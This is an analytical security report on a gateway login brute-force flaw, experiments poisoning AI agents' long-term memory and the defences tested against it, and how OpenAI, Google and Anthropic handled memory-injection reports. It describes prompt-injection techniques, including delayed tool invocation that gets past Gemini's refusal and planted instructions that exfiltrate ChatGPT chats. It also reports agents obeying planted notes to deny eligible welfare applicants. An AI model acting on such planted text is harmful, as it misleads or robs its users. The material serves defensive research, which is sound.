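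The new Origin check exempted requests with proxy headers, which are added by a reverse proxy (a server that passes visitors' requests on to the gateway). Two weeks later this exemption turned out to be exploitable too. GitHub Advisory Database's *Untrusted web origins can obtain authenticated operator.admin access in trusted-proxy mode* (2026) describes the flaw in gateways that rely on such a proxy to handle logins. If the owner's browser could reach the proxy, a hostile page could connect through it, inherit the owner's identity and obtain administrator access without guessing a password. The flaw scored 8.1 out of 10, higher than the original. The correction, *fix(gateway): enforce browser origin check regardless of proxy headers*, removed a single condition from the code.

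Both exemptions existed to keep legitimate connections working, but a hostile web page could qualify for both. The maintainers could have found the second by checking whether such a page could qualify for any of the remaining exemptions.

### The current limits

OpenClaw's *Rate limiting* sets out the present rules for failed logins.

| Source of the connection | Failures allowed | Lockout | Is localhost exempt? |
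|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tools and other non-browser clients | 10 a minute | 5 minutes | Yes, unless the owner changes it |
| Web pages using a WebSocket | 10 a minute | 5 minutes | No, and the owner cannot change it |
| Webhooks (automated messages from other services) | 20 a minute | 1 minute | No |

OpenClaw now counts failed logins from web pages on the same machine separately for each site, whereas the February fix counted them all together. Failures caused by one site therefore don't use up the attempts available to the owner's dashboard. An attacker with many domains would get a fresh set of guesses from each, but the Origin check should refuse those pages before they can guess.

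The exemption for non-browser clients still has a limitation. Some owners run a forwarder on the same machine as the gateway to relay traffic from elsewhere. If the forwarder adds no headers, the gateway cannot distinguish a stranger's connection from a local program's, so the stranger may get unlimited guesses. OpenClaw documents this and tells owners not to use such a forwarder as a security boundary for remote access.

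Browser makers have also closed part of the route. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), posted a week before Oasis published, proposed that the browser engine behind Chrome ask the user's permission before a page opens a WebSocket to a local address. It estimated that roughly 0.1% of page loads made such connections, some of them for fraud detection. Visualware, whose network tests the change affects, reports that Chrome 147 has enforced the prompt since April 2026, along with other Chromium-based browsers such as Edge. It also reports that Firefox and Safari had no equivalent restriction. Users can still click "allow", so a local service needs its own checks.

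### When a "hardening gap" is a vulnerability

The official advisory calls the flaw a "hardening gap" in its title and describes it as "serious, but conditional". "Hardening" doesn't fit well, because Oasis had a working exploit that got past the gateway's login, a boundary the maintainers had promised to enforce. The maintainers handled the flaw as a vulnerability despite the title.

The missing limit on password guesses is more usefully described as a conditional vulnerability. It is a recognised weakness (CWE-307) that becomes a vulnerability when someone outside the trust boundary can reach the login and has a realistic chance of guessing the credential in the time available. Both conditions were true of an OpenClaw installation with a common password. An installation with a long random token lacked the same control, but this attack would not have worked on it.

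The severity scores reflect the same disagreement about localhost. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, partly by where the attacker has to be. The entry in the GitHub Advisory Database scores this flaw 7.5 under CVSS version 3, as a network attack, but 5.7 under version 4, as an attack by someone local who already has some privileges. VulnCheck's *Password Brute-Force via Browser-Origin WebSocket Authentication Bypass* (2026), the official CVE record, scores it 7.5 as a network attack under both versions. VulnCheck's classification fits the facts better, since the attacker needs only a website and someone to visit it. A developer who sorted findings by GitHub's version 4 score would have ranked this flaw too low because the gateway listened only on localhost.

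OpenClaw's login limits also had smaller defects. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-5847-rm3g-23mw* describes how the webhook limiter could count one client as two if it used two forms of its address, which doubled its allowance from 20 guesses a minute to 40. That would cut the time for the 10,000-password list from about eight hours to four. GitHub Advisory Database's *Concurrent async auth attempts can bypass the intended shared-secret rate-limit budget* describes how a client could exceed the limit by sending several guesses at once, and its score is just 2.1. A review could list all of these findings as "login rate limit incomplete", but a developer can tell them apart by working out how many guesses each one gives a stranger, and against what kind of credential.

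Most of that calculation was possible before Oasis wrote an exploit. On 13 February the maintainers knew from the January flaw that a hostile page could reach the gateway, and they knew that some owners used passwords. They had no measurement of how fast a browser could guess, but even ten guesses a second would get through 10,000 passwords in under 17 minutes. The speed of the eventual fix suggests that it also took little work. That was enough evidence to justify a separate limit for browsers without waiting for a demonstration. Under OpenClaw's reporting policy, however, a report that made this argument without a working attack might have become a low-priority hardening item.

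No public record reports real-world abuse of the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added an assessment to the CVE record on 20 March 2026, listing exploitation as "none" and the technical impact as "total". Exploit Intel's *Password Brute-Force via Browser-Origin WebSocket Authentication Bypass* also lists no exploitation, and gives an estimated probability of exploitation within 30 days of 0.0009, or about one in 1,100. These records are only moderately reassuring about the period before the fix, because the gateway didn't log failed guesses from localhost. An owner whose password was guessed this way would have had no record of the attempts.

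## Experiments on poisoned agent memory and the cost of checking it

A developer could judge OpenClaw's missing login limit with arithmetic, because guessing speed and password length largely determine whether an attacker gets in. Missing memory validation is harder to judge. The harm from a false memory depends on whether the agent retrieves it, what else it retrieves and how much each affects the model's output, so researchers plant memories in test agents and measure what happens. Their 2026 results range from a filter that stopped the only entry planted in each run to one that stopped none of 360. Much of the difference comes from the kind of text the attacker plants.

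### Four controls under one name

"Memory validation" covers several controls that act at different moments. Screening inspects content before the agent stores it. Source recording labels each memory with its source, such as the user, a web page or another agent. Source ranking uses those labels to rank memories from trusted sources higher when the agent retrieves them. Isolation gives each user or customer a separate store, so that nobody can write into anyone else's.

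Most of these controls can take a little work or a lot, depending on the version. *Secure agent memory and state*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes five levels of maturity. Everyone shares one unchecked memory store at the lowest level, and the operator regularly stages attacks on its own agents at the highest. The table groups the levels in between by control, with details from AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* and *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*.

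| Control | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Check types, lengths and formats | Check every route into memory for injection and policy violations, and hold doubtful entries for a person to review |
| Source recording | Send memory events to a central log | Keep a full history of changes, sign each entry and verify the signature on every read |
| Source ranking | Not in AWS's levels | Not in AWS's levels |
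| Isolation | One partition per user or session, with basic access rules | Nested partitions, access only to those an agent needs, and alarms when an agent tries to cross between them |

The heavy versions do not all defend against the same attacker. A signature reveals that someone has altered an entry without going through the agent, but a false note that the agent saved itself gets a valid signature. Signing therefore mainly helps against someone who can already edit the store, and OpenClaw's policy on memory files put that attacker out of scope.

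AWS names four routes into memory: user input, tool results, messages from other agents, and consolidation, in which the agent merges old memories into long-term summaries. It warns against checking only user input. It also rates the absence of either screening or isolation as a high risk in any deployment.

### False facts in an assistant's memory

LongMemEval is a benchmark for chat assistants with long-term memory. Each of its 500 questions comes with about 50 past conversations, and the assistant has to find the answer in them. In August 2026, Karunanidhi used it in *Utility Under Attack* to test Aegis, an open-source memory layer from Karunanidhi's own company.

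Aegis stored each exchange between user and assistant as a separate memory, about 250 for each question, and retrieved the 15 best matches. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then answered using only those 15 or declined, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the result. Accuracy was 0.850 on a sample of 120 questions.

To build the attack, Karunanidhi gave a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each question and its correct answer. The model generated a plausible wrong answer and three short exchanges that stated it. In one exchange, the user asks how many Spotify playlists they have and the assistant answers 15, when the true number is 20. The exchanges reused the question's wording but contained no instructions, and Karunanidhi did not test variants to see which worked best.

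The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the corpus. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, or from 102 correct answers to 36. Aegis screened all 360 before storing them and blocked none.

The attack was more targeted than the 1.2% figure suggests. Three false memories targeted each test question, and the model that wrote them knew both the question and the answer. A false memory ranked first every time, and false memories filled three of the 15 places in the retrieved context, or 20%. The same number of false statements on random subjects would probably have done much less damage. An outsider can't predict most of what a person will ask an assistant, but some questions are easy to guess. For example, the owner of an email agent may well ask which bank account to pay an invoice into.

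### Why the filter missed them

Aegis screens entries in four stages. It checks length and structure, searches for personal data and secrets, applies rules for typical injection phrases, and finally uses a language model to classify doubtful entries. Its best configuration did well on ordinary prompt injection, catching 74% of direct attacks and 83% of indirect ones, in which the instructions arrive inside other content such as tool results.

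All of these stages check the text for recognisable features, such as a command to the model or a string that resembles a password. "You have 15 playlists" has none of these and differs from the true sentence only in the number. To reject it, the filter would need the correct number, which is what the agent uses its memory to look up. Karunanidhi concludes that no filter can reliably separate true statements from false ones by reading the text alone. The experiment covers only one filter, but the argument doesn't depend on how good the filter is.

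Screening also blocks some harmless text. Karunanidhi tested ten configurations on 339 harmless sentences containing words that often appear in attacks. The full Aegis pipeline flagged 3.5% of them, while two widely used detectors, ProtectAI's and LLM Guard, each flagged 42.8%. An agent using either detector could therefore lose two-fifths of its notes on security topics. On ordinary text, the two detectors flagged about 4%. The paper's abstract reports an 83% detection rate for Aegis alongside a 1.5% false-positive rate, but the 1.5% comes from the version without a language model, which caught 62% of indirect attacks. Its secret-detection stage made all of those detections, because the test attacks contained strings that resembled credentials.

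While loading the clean benchmark, Aegis also refused 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges (0.09%) because they contained password-like strings. None held an answer that the test needed. These were the only memories the filter rejected across these experiments, so it stopped no false ones.

### A cheap validator that did work

Hossain, Hossain and colleagues found almost the opposite in *The Containment Gap* (June 2026). They used LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, to simulate a government agent that approves or denies welfare claims. Applicants qualified if their income was below $40,000 and their household had more than two people. The researchers generated 250 synthetic claims from five regions, and the agent processed 40 of them in each run. At the eleventh claim, they added one entry to the agent's memory, a fake policy note telling it to deny applicants from Region B with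 incomes below $30,000.

With Qwen-2.5 3B, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, mean accuracy over three runs fell from 0.908 to 0.558. The agent wrongly denied 88.9% of eligible applicants from Region B, though that percentage is based on few decisions because each run of 40 claims contains only about eight from each region. The accuracy drop equals about 14 extra errors per run, so the model must have misjudged applicants from other regions too. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o followed the note just as consistently, but each made only five errors in 40 claims.

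The researchers then added a validator that compares each new entry with a short list of fixed text patterns. It took 0.016 milliseconds per write and reduced the attack's effect to zero with all three models. It rejected text from outside sources that contained an attempt to override policy or was not valid JSON, a structured data format. It also rejected any entry, whatever its source, that matched a pattern for denying a demographic group.

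Much of the difference from LongMemEval comes from the planted text. The fake policy note tells the agent what to do, and the researchers had written patterns for that kind of instruction. A benefits agent also has a narrow job, so its developer can require outside entries to be structured records. A personal assistant's memory is largely free text, so the same rule would remove most of it. Neither part of the validator would catch a false fact in the right format, such as a record that gives an applicant's income as $52,000 when it is really $25,000.

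Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that rewording could defeat their patterns. They don't report a false-positive rate for the validator. However, accuracy recovered fully with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, which suggests the validator didn't block anything the agent needed for this task.

A second experiment used a rule with five conditions and 80 claims per run. The false note lowered GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy only from 0.925 to 0.900, but it raised the rate of wrongful denials in Region B from 25% to 87.5%. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably miss this. With the validator on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered completely, while a sixth of GPT-4o-mini's targeted decisions still differed from the clean run. That difference may be noise in the model's answers, because its rate of wrongful denials returned to exactly 25%.

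The researchers also audited three frameworks (LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK) and found that none validated memory writes by default. The OpenAI SDK failed because it had no built-in memory, so the missing control had nothing to protect until a developer added memory.

### Ranking memories by source

If a filter can't recognise a false fact, the agent can still give less weight to memories from sources that an attacker could influence. Aegis gives each memory a trust value according to how it arrived: 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages and tool results, 0.7 for the user's own conversations in this experiment, and up to 1 for the most trusted tier. It then ranks memories by a weighted sum. Without the smaller terms for age, past usefulness and similar factors, the formula is:

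score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust value)

A false memory from the web outranks a genuine one from the user if its similarity advantage exceeds 0.7 × trust weight ÷ similarity weight. Aegis shipped with a similarity weight of 0.60 and a trust weight of 0.15, giving a threshold of 0.175. The planted memories echoed the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, well above the threshold. Accuracy was 0.317 with ranking switched on, statistically indistinguishable from 0.300 without it. Karunanidhi admits choosing the default by intuition, although this calculation would have shown the problem in advance.

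Karunanidhi then tried weights of 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raise the threshold to 0.544. The table shows the results of both settings for three memories with invented similarity values.

| Memory | Similarity | Trust value | Score with default weights | Score with higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted, phrased like the question | 0.72 | 0 | 0.432 | 0.324 |
| Trusted, contains the answer | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.345 | 0.425 |
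| Trusted, barely relevant | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.335 |

The higher weight ranks the trusted answer first, as intended, but it also ranks a barely relevant trusted memory above the untrusted one. If the untrusted memory is true and important, the agent might never see it.

In the original experiment, the higher weight raised accuracy to 0.475. That test was too easy in one respect, because only the false memories carried the untrusted label. Karunanidhi therefore built two more versions of the corpus for the same 120 questions. In the first, about a fifth of the harmless exchanges were also untrusted, though never the ones containing answers. The second had no false memories, but the exchanges containing the answers came from untrusted sources.

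| What the memory contained | Accuracy without source ranking | Accuracy with higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False memories, the only untrusted content | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| False memories and untrusted harmless exchanges | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| No false memories, but answers from untrusted sources | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

The 0.7000 figure is inflated because suppressing untrusted content also removed a lot of irrelevant material that could confuse the model. The 0.0417 means five correct answers out of 120. Ranking pushed the needed memories out of the top 15 for every question. The agent then declined to answer in about 96% of cases, which is safer than repeating a false fact but makes the memory almost useless.

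Real agents will rarely depend on untrusted sources for everything. Karunanidhi estimates that the loss is proportional, so an agent that gets 10% of its answers from untrusted sources would lose about 10% of all its answers. The share could be large for an email agent, since flight times, invoices and meeting changes all arrive in other people's messages.

According to Karunanidhi, no trust weight would work well with this formula, because any weight strong enough to stop an attacker also excludes honest outside content. This claim rests on arithmetic, since the experiment tried only two settings. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources, but has not built this. The existing results give some reason to doubt that it would work. The false memories never took more than three of the 15 places, so only a limit below three would make a difference.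 With the higher trust weight, they took only 1.3 places on average, but accuracy was still well below 0.850.

Ranking and limits both depend on correct labels. Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) treats memory integrity as a question of whether an attacker can "launder" an untrusted memory into a trusted one. For example, an agent might summarise a hostile web page and save the summary as its own note, which then counts as trusted. To prevent this, a developer has to record the text's origin when it first arrives and keep that record attached to every later summary.

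A developer can find out which of these effects will dominate by testing a ranking rule on a sample of an agent's own memories. The four runs on the two extra corpora cost $11.22 in model fees, so even a one-person project can afford this test.

### Attacks that need a shared memory

Isolating each user's memory addresses attacks by one user on another. The best-known example is MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025), which needs no special access but assumes that the attacker and the victim share a memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) re-evaluated it on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. All staff share the agent's memory, because a query that worked for one person is a useful example for the next.

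The attacker asks the agent normal questions but adds a claim that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. The agent saves these exchanges as examples. The attacker shortens the claim with each query, so the later entries look more ordinary. When a colleague asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve the examples and return the second patient's data.

Dong and colleagues had reported success rates above 70% on most datasets, largely with very little in the agent's memory beforehand. Sunil and colleagues tested 50 wordings of the attack on one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. When the agent started with six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient, the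 success rates fell to 6.67% and zero.

The agent retrieved only three memories per question, and the genuine ones crowded out the attacker's. When Sunil and colleagues raised the number to ten, the attack succeeded 38% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 27% against Llama. They infer that a real hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to poison.

The LongMemEval results make that inference doubtful. About 250 genuine memories per question gave little protection because the false ones matched the question more closely. The hospital agent compared texts by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, so it ranked genuine queries that named only the right patient above attack text that also contained a second patient's number. The 6.67% applies to one retrieval method and one question, so a developer should not treat a long history of legitimate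 use as a control.

An agent with a single user is not exposed to MINJA, because nobody else can send it queries. A service with many users can block the attack by giving each user a separate memory, but then what the agent learns from one user can't help another. AWS accepts shared stores that an operator deliberately sets up, such as a product knowledge base for support agents, and objects only to sharing by default.

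### Poisoning through web pages and tools

Isolating each user's memory doesn't stop an attacker who can plant text in material the agent reads. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on both shared and isolated memories. In a shared workplace assistant, any member of a chat channel can influence what the agent later tells the others. Where each user has an isolated memory, the attacker can instead put hostile text in a web page, document or email that the user's agent will process.

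Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, built a proof of concept for the second situation. Its travel assistant could read websites and kept a separate memory for each user, so a compromise would affect only the targeted user. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) also treats emails, documents and calendar events as the realistic route for an attack. It reports that agents with long-term memory currently tend to retain every interaction. An attacker may therefore not have to persuade the agent to save anything.

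In July 2026, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared the routes directly using a different benchmark, also named *MemPoison*. They tested ten models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and seven open-weight models) on 1,227 hand-checked cases. The cases were synthetic coding, office and personal-assistant tasks adapted from real conversations. The researchers gave each agent some harmless background, planted a memory, and later set a task that the memory could influence. The table gives the share of responses that matched the attacker's aim when the agents had no defence.

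| How the planted text arrived | Responses that followed it |
|---|---|
| Typed by a user | 60.56% |
| Returned by a tool | 63.82% |
| Sent by another agent | 63.85% |

Gao and colleagues describe content from tools and other agents as "a more critical attack surface". A gap of about three percentage points only weakly supports this, especially since one model, GLM-4-32B, was more vulnerable to text from users (68%) than from tools (64%). The undefended agents also stored all the planted text automatically, so the percentages measure how much harm the text does once it is in memory, not how easily an attacker can get it there.

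A false memory planted through a tool does about as much damage as one planted by a hostile user. The attacker doesn't need an account to plant one through a tool, so single-user agents are exposed too.

### What the defences cost

The MemPoison cases come in three levels of difficulty. In a direct attack, one entry contains the whole lie, for example that a company's software has moved to a new address, which the attacker controls. A split attack spreads the lie over several entries that look harmless separately. A dormant attack plants an entry, such as an instruction to copy the monthly financial report to an outside address, that takes effect only in a certain situation. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against some of the defences Gao and colleagues tested.

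| Defence | Correct answers with no attack | Direct attacks | Split attacks | Dormant attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Source ranking | 94.0% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check before storage | 93.7% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges each entry | 93.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and source ranking | 93.8% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

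The consistency check compares a new entry with the agent's existing memory and rejects it if the two appear to conflict, so it can catch some lies that a filter reading only the new text would miss. Source ranking did little against direct attacks but worked well against attacks split across several memories, because the agents retrieved only three memories at a time and losing one fragment could break the attack. Combining the defences worked best, which is decent evidence for defence in depth, at least against attackers who don't adapt to it.

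All four defences appear to reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point, but this figure understates the loss they could cause. The consistency check and the novelty filter admitted the harmless background memories without inspecting them. Source ranking gave those memories full trust, so the test never put necessary information in an untrusted source, the condition that sharply reduced accuracy in Karunanidhi's experiment. For defences with an adjustable threshold, Gao and colleagues aimed to keep 85% of harmless memories, and so accepted losing about one in seven.

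The consistency check can also flag legitimate changes. It treats words such as "update" and "replace" as warning signs, and a customer's real change of address conflicts with the old one just as a false change would. Gao and colleagues illustrated the extreme case with a control that rejects every new entry. It cut successful attacks to 3.7%, but on tasks that required a legitimate update, the agent was right only 2.2% of the time.

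A defence from Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory a trust score and stored only those above a threshold. It was too strict with one model and too lenient with another. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates. Of those 82, 54 were malicious, and all 54 had perfect scores. The same model acted as both agent and guard in each run, so it may have accepted its own reasoning. The scoring also used the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital would not have.

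Another option is to confirm that the user wants something remembered. Microsoft advises operators to do this, and to avoid letting untrusted sources create memories on their own. Asking the user suits a single-user agent because the owner often knows whether a fact is true. But it interrupts them more often, and the MemoryTrap attack got past an approval prompt.

A developer can also leave the memory unchanged and check the actions that depend on it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a system that keeps a ledger of what the agent has done and checks remembered claims against it before a decision. In a test on a LangChain agent with GPT-4o-mini, forged memories never succeeded and the system blocked none of the agent's legitimate operation. Another defence, SENTINEL, blocked half of the legitimate operation, and attackers who adapted to it succeeded every time. The ledger protects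 only the decisions that the developer has connected to it. Its entries also do not expire by default, so an identity check from last year could still let the agent skip a new one today.

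## How vendors handled reports of planted memories

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers showed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that outside content could change what their assistants remembered. Their attacks worked on released products, whereas the experiments described above used test agents. The vendors mostly left outside content able to reach memory and changed something else, such as how data could leave the assistant or how much authority a memory had.

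### The two ChatGPT reports of 2024

OpenAI's ChatGPT has a memory feature, on by default, that saves facts about the user and adds them to the model's context in later chats. In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported that other people's content could write to this memory. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes three routes: a Google document opened through a connected app, an uploaded image and a web page. ChatGPT at first refused to save memories while browsing, and Rehberger could bypass this refusal only some of the time. Injected text could also plant dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones.

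OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the attack damages the integrity of the user's stored memories, and integrity is one of the three properties in MITRE's definition of a vulnerability. Under the stricter definition, whether this is a vulnerability depends on whether ChatGPT was supposed to stop outside content from writing to memory. ChatGPT resisted the attack while browsing, which suggests that OpenAI wanted some such boundary, at least for web pages.

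Rehberger sent a second report in June, this time with a way to steal data. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a website that plants an instruction in memory. The instruction makes ChatGPT load an invisible image from the attacker's server and put the user's messages in the image's address. In the macOS app, this sent the attacker all of the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, including those in future chats. OpenAI released a fix in September 2024.

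OpenAI had known since April 2023 that image addresses could leak data, and in December 2023 it added a safety check on them to the web version of ChatGPT. The newer macOS and Android apps shipped with the same flaw. The September fix stopped the leak, but a website or document could still plant memories.

The second attack is another example of what MITRE calls a composite, because it needed both a writable memory and a way to send data out. Removing either would have stopped the theft, but blocking the way to send data out was probably easier, because software can check where an image comes from but can't reliably recognise a false memory from its text. Blocking the image also protects against injections that never touch memory. However, it doesn't stop false memories from misleading the user, and the theft becomes possible again if someone finds another way to send data out.

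### Later attacks on ChatGPT's memory

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes another way to leak user data, which the security company reported in December 2024. ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories. But Tenable got SearchGPT to pass on instructions that ChatGPT then followed, so a comment under a news article could plant memories and leak existing ones. Tenable's timeline ends in March 2025 with repeated requests for an update and no fix. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* adds that OpenAI still had not fixed some bypasses of its address check that Rehberger had reported in October 2024.

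SecurityWeek reports that ChatGPT normally didn't allow memory in the same chat as connectors, which give it access to services such as email. Radware, another security company, got past this restriction by using a shared file to plant rules in memory that made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker before every reply. According to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data*, Radware reported this in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed the specific routes on 16 December.

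OpenAI has continued to work on preventing data theft, and its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes safeguards against theft through web addresses. Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks* reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a product that browses and acts for the user, with memory across sessions disabled. Leaving out memory removes the need to validate what it stores, although users lose the convenience.

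OpenAI also changed which reports it accepts. In March 2026 it opened a bug bounty for safety problems that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent into doing something harmful or leaking sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. Rehberger could now submit his first report to this program, but OpenAI might not count a false memory alone as harmful. The browsing version probably wouldn't have met the 50% threshold.

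### Google's low rating for Gemini

Rehberger reported a similar attack on Google's Gemini in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. Gemini generally refused to use sensitive tools, including memory, while it was processing untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how a document could get around this by delaying its request to save a memory until the user's next message. The user asks Gemini to summarise the document, and the summary ends with a harmless-looking question. If the user answers "yes", "sure" or "no", Gemini treats the reply as permission and saves the attacker's false facts.

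Google assessed planted memories in Gemini as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. Fudzilla's *Researcher gives Google Gemini dementia* (2025) reports the reasons Google gave Ars Technica. Google considered the attack unlikely because it required tricking the user into summarising a hostile document and then triggering the hidden instruction. It considered the impact low because memory had a limited effect on a user's session. It also said the method was not a scalable route for abuse.

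Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, based the probability rating on what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. The impact rating covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, as well as the number of users at risk. A report rated low on both earned public credit but no money.

The low likelihood rating is open to doubt. People routinely ask an assistant to summarise other people's documents, and almost any direct answer to the question would trigger the attack. But whenever Gemini wrote to memory, it showed a notice linking to the saved information, so an attentive user could delete the false entry. Rehberger acknowledged this but expected many people to ignore the notice. Nobody had measured how many would, so a medium rating would have been at least as easy to defend as a low one. With impact still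 rated low, a medium likelihood would have raised the reward only to between $100 and $500.

Google had a better case for rating the impact low. Only paying subscribers had the feature, and Rehberger's demonstration saved false personal details without stealing anything. But memory persists into later sessions, so the effect on one session is a poor measure of the harm. Rehberger had published the ChatGPT attack in September, so Google also knew that a planted memory could become spyware if the assistant could send data out.

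The third reason made sense for theft from a chosen victim, since the attacker had to get a document to that person. It was weaker for an attacker who didn't care who the victims were, because the same document could work on many people. In early 2025, though, there was little public evidence that anyone wanted to plant memories on that scale.

Leaving the report without an immediate fix was also normal for Google. Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that about one in six of more than 140 reports on generative AI had led to mitigations, close to the rate across Google's wider bug bounty programme. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that Google responded to an earlier delayed attack by restricting how Gemini displayed links, then took no further steps against the delayed instructions because no known way to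 extract the data remained.

Several of the facts behind the low rating changed within a year. In April 2025, Tenable reported that a hostile web page could plant searches in a victim's Google history, and that Gemini then read those searches as instructions to leak saved information. Google rolled back the affected model. Tenable found a second leak through Gemini's browsing tool, and Google fixed that too. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Permanent memory poisoning was one of their five classes of threat.

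More people also gained access to memory. PPC Land reports that Gemini's broader memory feature arrived in August 2025, and MediaPost reports that it is on by default and learns preferences from earlier conversations. Such a feature may give users less warning than the notice Rehberger saw, because it doesn't need an explicit request to save something. A rating based on a small number of paying users needed review at that point, even if no one had sent Google a new exploit.

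In October 2025 Google launched a dedicated bug bounty for AI. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes prompt injection as such but includes attacks that modify a victim's account or data, or persistently manipulate their AI environment. A planted memory seems to fit that description. Google could still rate a given report as minor, but under the new rules lasting manipulation counts as a harm in its own right.

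### Anthropic's change to Claude Code

In the version of Claude Code that Cisco's researchers tested, the first 200 lines of each memory file went into the system prompt, the basic instructions that shape the model's behaviour. Cisco's account of the MemoryTrap attack gives this as the reason planted memories had so much influence. The malicious package rewrote those files, and Claude Code then recommended, without any warning, putting an access key directly in a project's shared source code. The package also changed a setting on the computer so that memory would switch back on if the developer disabled it.

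Cisco reports that Anthropic treats the person using the machine as fully trusted. Scripts running as that person are therefore allowed by design to change Claude Code's settings and memories, and users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This closely resembles OpenClaw's rule on memory files. The argument is strong in this case because a package that can run code as the developer can usually read their keys or alter their projects too. It can also edit the memory files directly, so checks on what Claude Code itself writes to memory would not have stopped it.

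Anthropic nevertheless stopped placing user memories in Claude Code's system prompt as of version 2.1.50, which Cisco says significantly reduces their power to override other instructions. This was hardening, because the attack crossed no boundary that Anthropic had promised to enforce. The change also limits the authority of other false notes, including any that the agent saves after reading a hostile web page.

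Memory and instruction files can still be harmful. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes University of Washington tests of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in July 2026. Instructions already in memory and instruction files succeeded more often than instructions from outside. The most capable models refused to carry out the instructions but left them in place for the next session.

### Companies that plant recommendations

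By February 2026, Microsoft (2026) had found attempts to plant memories outside laboratories. Businesses were doing it for marketing, using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens an assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future conversations.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package for adding the buttons to a website.

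These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text or whether anyone received worse advice. A single prompt could have appeared in one email or in thousands. Microsoft also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. The count could also be too low. The search queries Microsoft published for other companies to use look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", so they would miss a prompt with different wording.

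Even so, the finding weakens the argument that planting memories doesn't scale. A company can put one button on a popular page and reach every visitor who clicks it, and it has a commercial reason to do so. A developer assessing the same weakness now has to consider businesses seeking favourable recommendations as well as criminals seeking data. The finding doesn't show that Google misjudged the Gemini report in 2025, because a button is easier to distribute than a hostile document.

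The buttons also expose a weakness in controls that rely on a memory's source. Microsoft's protections for its assistants include separating the user's instructions from outside content. A prompt from a link arrives where the user would type, so a simple version of this separation would treat it as the user's instruction. An assistant could avoid this by treating text from a link as outside content until the user has read and confirmed it.

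### What led vendors to act

The table compares six of the reports. All of them involved information that persists across sessions.

| Report | What the attack achieved | Did it send data out? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, May 2024 | Added or deleted memories | No | OpenAI closed it as a model safety issue |
| ChatGPT, June 2024 | Copied current and future chats to the attacker | Yes | OpenAI blocked the way out |
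| Gemini, December 2024 | Added false memories | No | Google rated likelihood and impact low |
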